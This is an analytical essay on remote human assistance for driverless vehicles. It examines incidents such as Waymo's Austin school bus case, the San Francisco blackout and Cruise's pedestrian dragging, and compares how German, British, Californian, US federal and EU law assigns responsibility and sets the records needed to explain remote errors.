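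Working hours vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's do just under seven hours of active work a day and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at the desk.

The companies gave several reasons for keeping the frequency of requests secret. Waymo told Markey that the number would help competitors and is "not material to understanding the performance" of its software, because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that companies count such things differently and that comparisons could mislead. This concern has some merit, since a company whose cars request help early, as a precaution, would look worse than one whose cars request it only when they are stuck. But companies could avoid much of the problem by publishing the number of answers their cars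 used.

Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6 percent did by 2026. The company presents this as progress, and it probably is, but the share could have fallen without a drop in the total number of remote interactions.

### Whether a car can refuse bad advice

All the companies assured Markey that the software keeps driving while it waits for an answer and will not act on dangerous advice. Waymo gave an example, also published as a video, in which an assistant proposed a route but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. The car set off once the road was clear. Because the car had detected the cyclist itself, its response did not depend on whether the assistant had overlooked the cyclist or was looking at an old picture. Zoox claimed more generally that its car would not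 act on out-of-date guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

A car can apply that test only if it has its own evidence about the danger. The software can compare a path proposed by an assistant with everything its sensors detect, but an assistant's answer to a factual question may replace the car's own assessment of the thing it would need to check. For example, if the software cannot tell whether an object is a bag or a rock and the assistant calls it a bag, the car may have no other grounds for refusing to drive over it. May Mobility's approvals raise a similar difficulty because they lift some of the vehicle's normal limits.

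The companies can also cite their overall safety records. Waymo told Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Remote staff were advising the cars throughout, so any serious crashes caused by bad advice were too few to cancel out that advantage. But the crash figures omit mistakes that don't lead to a crash, such as wrongly passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

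As a final safeguard, a car that gets no usable answer can stop. Several companies said their vehicles would pull over if the connection failed, but Markey's office noted that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm this first. In its account of the outage, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and the late answers contributed to congestion. Many cars stood waiting at intersections, and the company suspended its service.

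As a rough calculation, if 70 agents are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can give 140 answers a minute. If 700 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits five minutes. The wait could be longer in practice, because agents can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. By the time an agent looks at the last car's intersection, the traffic there will have changed.

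On an ordinary day, the cars' problems are usually unrelated, so requests are spread out. In the blackout the requests had a common cause, and hiring more staff to prepare for that would have been expensive. The assistants were also repeatedly confirming much the same fact. Someone who knew about the power cut could have informed the whole fleet at once, and Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively. Each car would still have to check its own intersection for other traffic.

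### A school bus in Austin

The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is the best-documented case of a robotaxi acting on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of a wide, undivided street. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and stopped first. Three vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road, and another passed it on the Waymo's side before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove on, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

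NTSB investigators have not yet published what the assistant could see. The bus was across the road from the car, with a turning lane and a traffic lane between them. The three vehicles that used that traffic lane could have briefly blocked the view of the flashing lights. The assistant may also have had a poor picture, looked at the wrong thing, or misunderstood the rule. Each of these causes would call for a different remedy.

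Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had caused the mistake. The NTSB had already reported that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake was not made by one of Waymo's overseas staff. Ordinary network delay is also unlikely to explain it, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past. Even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the signals on. A frozen or badly damaged picture could still explain the mistake.

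The wording of the question may have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" covers both the type of vehicle and the state of its lights. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant couldn't see them. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would have given the car more information.

The car had stopped for the bus by itself, so it had its own evidence to weigh against the answer. Suppose its software had put the probability that the signals were on at 90 percent, and suppose assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule still leaves a 16 percent chance that the signals are on. That is far too high for passing a bus that may be letting children off, when the car could wait a little longer or ask a second person. If the software's initial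 probability had been only 50 percent, the remaining chance would be 2 percent. Waymo has not disclosed what probability the software assigned or how it weighs an assistant's answer against its own.

A check for collisions would not have stopped the car either, because the lane ahead was apparently clear. Drivers must stop for a school bus partly because a child may step out from somewhere the driver cannot see. A car that stops only after its sensors detect the child loses the protection that the law provides.

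### After the software fix

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. They received 12 citations for passing stopped buses between 25 September and 14 November 2025, according to the recall notice Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In those cases the software could make the mistake without human input. Waymo explained, in a passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, that because its cars are designed not to obstruct buses, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and drive on to clear the road.

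Waymo installed a correction on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on 12 January, but violations continued in the meantime. In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, but the company declined.

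The correction dealt with a car that wrongly decides to move. It could not protect against a wrong answer from an assistant unless it also stopped the car from acting on that answer. It may have led cars to send more questions about buses, by making them less likely to proceed without help, but nobody has published figures that would confirm this.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

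NHTSA will try to "identify the causes" of the later incidents, according to its filing, which Engadget quotes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Wrong answers from remote staff could be one cause, but so far the public record links only the 12 January incident to a wrong answer. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

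The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. It had also taken up a later case, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says the final report will probably take one to two years from the start of the investigation in January. Until then, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the assistant had a clear picture and misread it, or never had a clear picture.

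### Moving a car after it has hit someone

After a collision, the question for a remote guide is instead whether it is safe to move the car. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with the engineering firm Exponent examining the technical causes, and published their findings in January 2024. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic. The car did this without waiting for approval, so remote staff gave no bad advice but also had no chance to prevent the dragging.

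Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software detected the legs briefly but did not keep track of them. If the car had stayed where it was and sent an assistant that picture with the question "Is anyone under the vehicle?", the assistant could have checked and might have seen her. A picture from the front camera would not have been enough, because the road ahead can look empty even when someone is underneath the car.

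The first video clip to reach Cruise lasted about three seconds and ended before the dragging. Employees obtained the full recording early the next morning. The short clip was accurate, but it would have looked the same if the car had stopped and stayed still, so nobody could use it to check what the car did next. Cruise later changed the software on 950 cars so they would stay still after similar collisions.

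In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a remote assistant took part in the decision to move a Waymo car. A 9-year-old girl got out of a car that was queuing near her school and ran into the road in front of that car. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

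*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car had slowed to less than 6 miles an hour before the impact. Hard braking would bring a car from 17 to 6 miles an hour in a little over half a second. With Waymo's usual delay, a remote person would need about 0.3 seconds of that time to receive the picture and return a command. The time left is shorter than a human reaction, so a remote person could not have prevented this collision. Waymo also calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour, but that figure comes from its own model.

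After the collision, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street. The NTSB account does not describe what the assistant could see then. Before the car moved, the assistant needed to know that nobody was under or close beside it. The girl had walked to the kerb on the car's side of the road, and other children were nearby. Seeing a child on the pavement would have helped confirm this only if the assistant could tell that she was the one the car had hit.

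The incident ended without further harm, which is some evidence that the assistant chose well. But the girl was already on her feet, so a careless instruction might also have caused no harm. NHTSA is investigating both how the car was driving before the impact and what Waymo did afterward.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA describe two crashes in Austin that happened while a remote operator was driving. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence in July 2025, and another hit a barricade at a construction site in January 2026. Both obstacles were stationary, so the operators only had to judge where the car was in relation to them, which is difficult from flat video. NHTSA publishes a short written account of each crash, without the operator's video or the delay on the link, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators failed to see the obstacles or misjudged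 the distance.

Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour reduces the damage an operator can do, but a car at that speed travels 2.2 metres during a half-second delay. Tesla did not give Markey any figures for its delay.

The car could in principle have stopped itself. Tesla's letter describes a "safety envelope" for remote commands. An operator must start from a standstill, and the software limits speed and acceleration and accepts commands only after checking the connection and the vehicle's health. None of these measures would detect a fence. The letter does not mention automatic braking for obstacles while an operator is driving, although its list may not be complete.

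Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its published letter. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential. Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks, which leaves open whether their advice ever contributed to an incident.

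### Cars that did not ask

Some incidents may have involved no remote decision. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). The cars failed to recognise the signs of a closure and continued at freeway speed. A car that does not recognise a closure has no obvious reason to request help, and the published summary doesn't mention any requests.

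Waymo restricted its freeway service and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. In November 2026 the California regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then filed a further recall for closed lanes and another for intersections where a person is directing traffic, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The intersection recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

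In these incidents, the software failed to request help when it should have. They would not lower any remote assistant's score, so a company's cars could still drive into closed lanes even if its staff answered every question correctly.

### From incidents to an error rate

To calculate an error rate for remote assistants, we need to know how many answers they gave and how many were wrong. The Austin case gives us one wrong answer, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many such questions assistants answered that winter. One error would be a rate of 0.1 percent if they answered a thousand, or 10 percent if they answered ten.

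Counting violations instead of answers doesn't help much. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that by mid-January 2026, Waymo cars had received 24 citations in Austin since the start of the school year, while the district had issued more than 7,000 to vehicles of all kinds. Comparing these numbers is informative only if we also know how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, but that figure covers the whole country, not just Austin.

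An assistant police chief for the district made a different comparison, saying that about 98 percent of people who received a citation did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because it is between a whole fleet and individual car owners, who each meet far fewer buses. But the chief had a point, since copies of the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake. Wrong answers from remote assistants might be less uniform, unless a confusing question or a poor camera angle misled many of them in the same way.

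The companies have much of the missing information. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents by "correctness and handling time" and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility keeps a database of its staff's interactions with vehicles. In 2025, Waymo also paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. The auditors examined training, daily practice, and whether the work met the industry's definition of assistance, but Waymo's description of the audit does not include a rate of correct answers.

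A single average could also hide the errors that matter most. Waymo's agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. If 99 requests in 100 were easy and agents got 99.9 percent of those right, but only 80 percent of the hard ones, the overall figure would be 99.7 percent. A useful disclosure would separate the answers by type of question and count only those that the car received before it had resolved the matter itself. If an auditor then checked 3,000 randomly chosen answers about school buses and found no mistakes, the true error rate for those questions would very probably be below one in a thousand.

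The auditor would need a reliable way to tell which answers were right. Someone who replays the video the assistant saw may make the same mistake, especially if the picture was unclear. In Austin, the evidence that exposed the error included footage from cameras on the bus. Most robotaxi queries are about things that have no cameras, such as a bag in the road or a dark traffic light.

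## Law and responsibility for a remote mistake

It is still unknown why the assistant wrongly answered "No" in the Austin school bus incident, and who could most easily have prevented the mistake depends on the reason.

| Why the answer was wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The assistant misread a clear picture | The assistant, or an employer who gave better training |
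| The picture was frozen or out of date, with no warning | Whoever designed the link and the screen |
| The question had two possible meanings | Whoever wrote the question |
| The assistant was rushing | The employer who set the staffing and time targets |
| The car had strong evidence against the answer | Whoever designed the driving software |

Waymo develops the software, runs the fleet and trains the staff. Another taxi firm might buy its cars from one company and hire remote staff from another, and each of the three could then blame the others for a mistake.

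Courts in many countries would ask whether anyone was negligent, that is, failed to take reasonable care. An assistant who gives a sensible answer based on a misleading picture has probably taken reasonable care, but one who answers "No" without being able to see the lights may not have. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so an injured person would normally claim from the company even if the assistant was negligent. Product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. But the injured person generally has to show what went wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence.

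### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full throughout the accident, so its level was a very weak check on whether the reactor had enough water. Newspapers reported the accident as human error, although the plant's designers had chosen what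 the operators could see.

In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking down instead of at the road, so some of the blame was fair. Elish objects that focusing on the operator can hide the role of other people who had as much control or more.

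Blame sometimes falls on the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to detect the fault and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. These cases show that moral crumple zones can occur, but not how common they are. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

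Remote assistants may be less exposed to public blame than safety drivers because the public never sees them. In Austin, the citations and investigations have concerned Waymo, and the assistant remains unnamed. Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences while the system is on. The greater risk for an assistant may come from the company. Waymo suspends an assistant's certification after a mistake. This is a sensible precaution, but it is unfair if a bad picture caused the mistake and nobody checks for that.

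### "The vehicle decides"

The opposite worry is that nobody is held responsible for the mistake. Companies stress that their assistants only advise and that the vehicle makes the decision. This is often accurate, but companies can also use it to avoid questions. When Senator Markey asked about incidents, for example, Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks.

The two worries are compatible. After an incident like the one in Austin, a company could tell a regulator that the software was driving and tell a reporter that a person made a mistake. Both statements would be true, but the company still would not have explained why the software accepted the person's answer.

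A law that depends on job titles could miss the people it was meant to cover, because people use the same title for different jobs. Shi and colleagues found that a United Nations discussion document uses "remote management" to include remote driving, while other researchers use the term only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching.

A law can make one organisation responsible for both the software and the remote staff, so that an injured person does not have to prove which of them failed. Compensation alone does not reveal the cause, though, so the same mistake could happen again.

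### Germany's technical supervisor

A German act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Luther, *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, such a vehicle needs no driver but must have a human "technical supervisor" who can intervene in an emergency.

Sections 1d to 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act set out what the vehicle and its supervisor must do. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data for judging the situation. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving system at any time. If the link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, which the Bundestag, the German parliament, defined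 as a stop in the safest possible place.

An accompanying regulation sets the supervisor's qualifications, which have included a technical degree or diploma, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. California's rules are much less strict and require no technical qualification for a remote assistant.

Most of the responsibility falls on the vehicle's *keeper*, the person or company that runs it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, note that the act focuses on keepers, not drivers, and that a private owner could hardly meet the duties. The keeper must make sure someone does the supervisor's job, and is liable for injuries even without fault. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service lists the supervisor as a new liable party. Supervisors are liable only if they were at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover them.

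### Great Britain's licensed operators

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for the technology from responsibility for the journey. An "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator, which can be the same company, must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

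The act also limits when a company can excuse a mistake by saying that the vehicle made the decision. A vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company that relies on a remote person to brake in time therefore cannot treat the journey as self-driving.

But the act leaves many details to regulations and licence conditions, including what remote staff must see, what training or licence they need, and which of their exchanges with the vehicle the operator must record. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

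Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. For remote driving, the Law Commission recommended that drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. This would protect them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, provided someone has recorded the failure.

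### California's rules

California has the most detailed of these rules on remote assistants. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced their approval in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to vehicles in commercial service.

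| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence held for three years, and a state permit |
| Driving record | No requirement | No at-fault injury crash in that time, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
| Stopping the vehicle | Must be able to | Must be able to |
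| Fatigue | No requirement | Company must explain how it prevents fatigue |

The rules do not require an assistant's licence to be American. Companies must record where each licence was issued, so a Philippine licence appears to be enough. The lack of a fatigue requirement for assistants is harder to justify, because someone near the end of a 12-hour shift could misjudge a school bus whether or not they are steering the vehicle.

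The definitions of both jobs follow SAE's J3016. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the department changed its draft after companies objected that it did not match industry standards. But the power to stop the vehicle goes beyond the British standard for remote assistance.

Before testing or operating driverless vehicles, a company must give the DMV a description of its *safety case*, the argument and evidence that the vehicles are safe enough. The description must cover what data the assistant receives, how the data help the assistant understand the situation, and the average and maximum delays. The company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, a question that the San Francisco blackout made urgent. The DMV can refuse or withdraw a permit, but it lets companies summarize their evidence instead of submitting all of it, and lets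 them redact business secrets from public copies.

A company testing vehicles must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and one operating them commercially must also show that it can pay court judgments. The rules leave the question of who was negligent in a particular case to the state's general law. But a company cannot protect its permit by blaming a contractor, because the DMV can suspend the permit over the acts of employees or contractors. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer.

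The DMV's required reports could still omit an error like the one in Austin. Each month, companies testing driverless vehicles must report any vehicle that stopped in a traffic lane and needed someone to retrieve or drive it, and must state whether remote assistance had tried to move it. If an assistant wrongly gets a car moving again, the mistake would not appear in these reports, because no one had to retrieve or drive the car.

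### Federal rules in the United States

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles, while the states license drivers and set most liability rules. Remote assistants do not fit easily into either category. In a letter dated 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. At that time, no federal rule required the people who advise robotaxis to hold a licence, or set a training standard, maximum delay or minimum view for them.

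NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can seek a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. Software that accepts a person's wrong answer too readily might count as a defect, but it is less clear that poor training of that person would. The Austin incident would not have appeared in the crash reports because there was no collision.

General laws on honesty also apply. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging in the San Francisco collision, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

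### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much. Under other articles, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The systems must log events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The act does not settle who compensates an injured person.

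The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats only some robots as high-risk. A robot qualifies if its AI performs a safety function and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the robot. AI that stops a warehouse robot from hitting people could meet this test, while AI that only decides which shelf to visit probably would not. Other systems qualify because of their use, such as AI that keeps a water supply running safely.

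Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and trucks that need EU type approval, but the European Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Lawmakers negotiating the 2026 amendment also considered treating machinery this way, so a robot manufacturer needs to check the amended text.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products, which includes most of the robots that the act covers.

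### Whether the overseer must have enough information

A person in charge provides little protection if they cannot tell when the machine is wrong. Some of these rules address the quality of the information the overseer receives, but none sets a measurable standard for it.

The clearest requirement is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and covers many mobile robots but not ordinary road vehicles. Where an autonomous machine needs a supervisor, it must send that person enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, its movement and whether it is safely positioned, and alert them to dangers that require intervention. The supervisor may restart the machine remotely only if they can see where it is moving and working, directly or through a camera.

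For road vehicles, German law comes closest to requiring adequate information for the remote supervisor, since the data must allow the supervisor to judge the proposed manoeuvre. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect problems and interpret output, which implies that they need adequate information. But its wording is general, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a 300-millisecond delay or a missing camera angle made oversight ineffective.

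California requires companies to explain how their data support situation awareness, but it does not set a level of awareness that an assistant must reach before answering a car's question. It is stricter when a firefighter or police officer calls about a car, requiring someone with "situational awareness" of the car to answer within 30 seconds. The rules do not define that term or extend the requirement to assistants advising the car.

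A rule that supervisors may approve a manoeuvre only when the data are good enough could create a moral crumple zone, because a company can blame them for approving one on poor data even if it also expects quick answers. The company therefore needs to let staff answer "can't tell" without penalty, and the vehicle needs a safe response to that answer. Regulators could also require companies to test their staff on recorded scenes under normal working conditions. A high error rate would be evidence against the whole arrangement as well as the individuals who made the mistakes.

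### The records needed to explain an error

To find out why a remote guide gave a wrong answer, an investigator needs at least five records. Neither Germany's list of data nor California's crash-recorder rule clearly requires all of them.

| Record | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| The question or proposal sent to the guide | Only the times of approved manoeuvres | Not listed |
| The images as they appeared on the guide's screen | Not listed | Sensor data from the car, not the guide's screen |
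| The age of those images | Partly: delay and capacity of the link | Not listed |
| The guide's answer | Yes, as information sent to the vehicle | Not listed |
| The vehicle's own assessment | Partly: system monitoring data | Not listed, but the DMV may request object-tracking data |

The two systems also differ in when a company must save data. German law requires it whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses. California requires the recorder to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and keep it for three years. The Austin car hit nothing, so California's rule would not have required Waymo to save anything.

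California's rule also does not require data from after the impact, when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. It applies only while the automated driving system is driving, so as worded it does not cover a crash during remote driving. Companies may well record more than the rule requires, and the DMV can ask for more, but it can obtain only data that a company has kept.

Missing records can also determine who pays. Under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has shown that their claim is plausible. If the company doesn't, the court can presume that its product was defective. Companies therefore have a reason to keep evidence that might clear them.

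The images on the remote assistant's screen are probably the most important record to add. A car's cameras may store a sharp picture of flashing lights while the assistant receives a blurred or frozen one. An investigator who replays only the car's copy would conclude that the assistant had missed something obvious. Saving the assistant's version should take little storage, about 75 megabytes for a minute of video at ten megabits a second. The company could delete it after a few months if nobody had questioned the assistant's answer.
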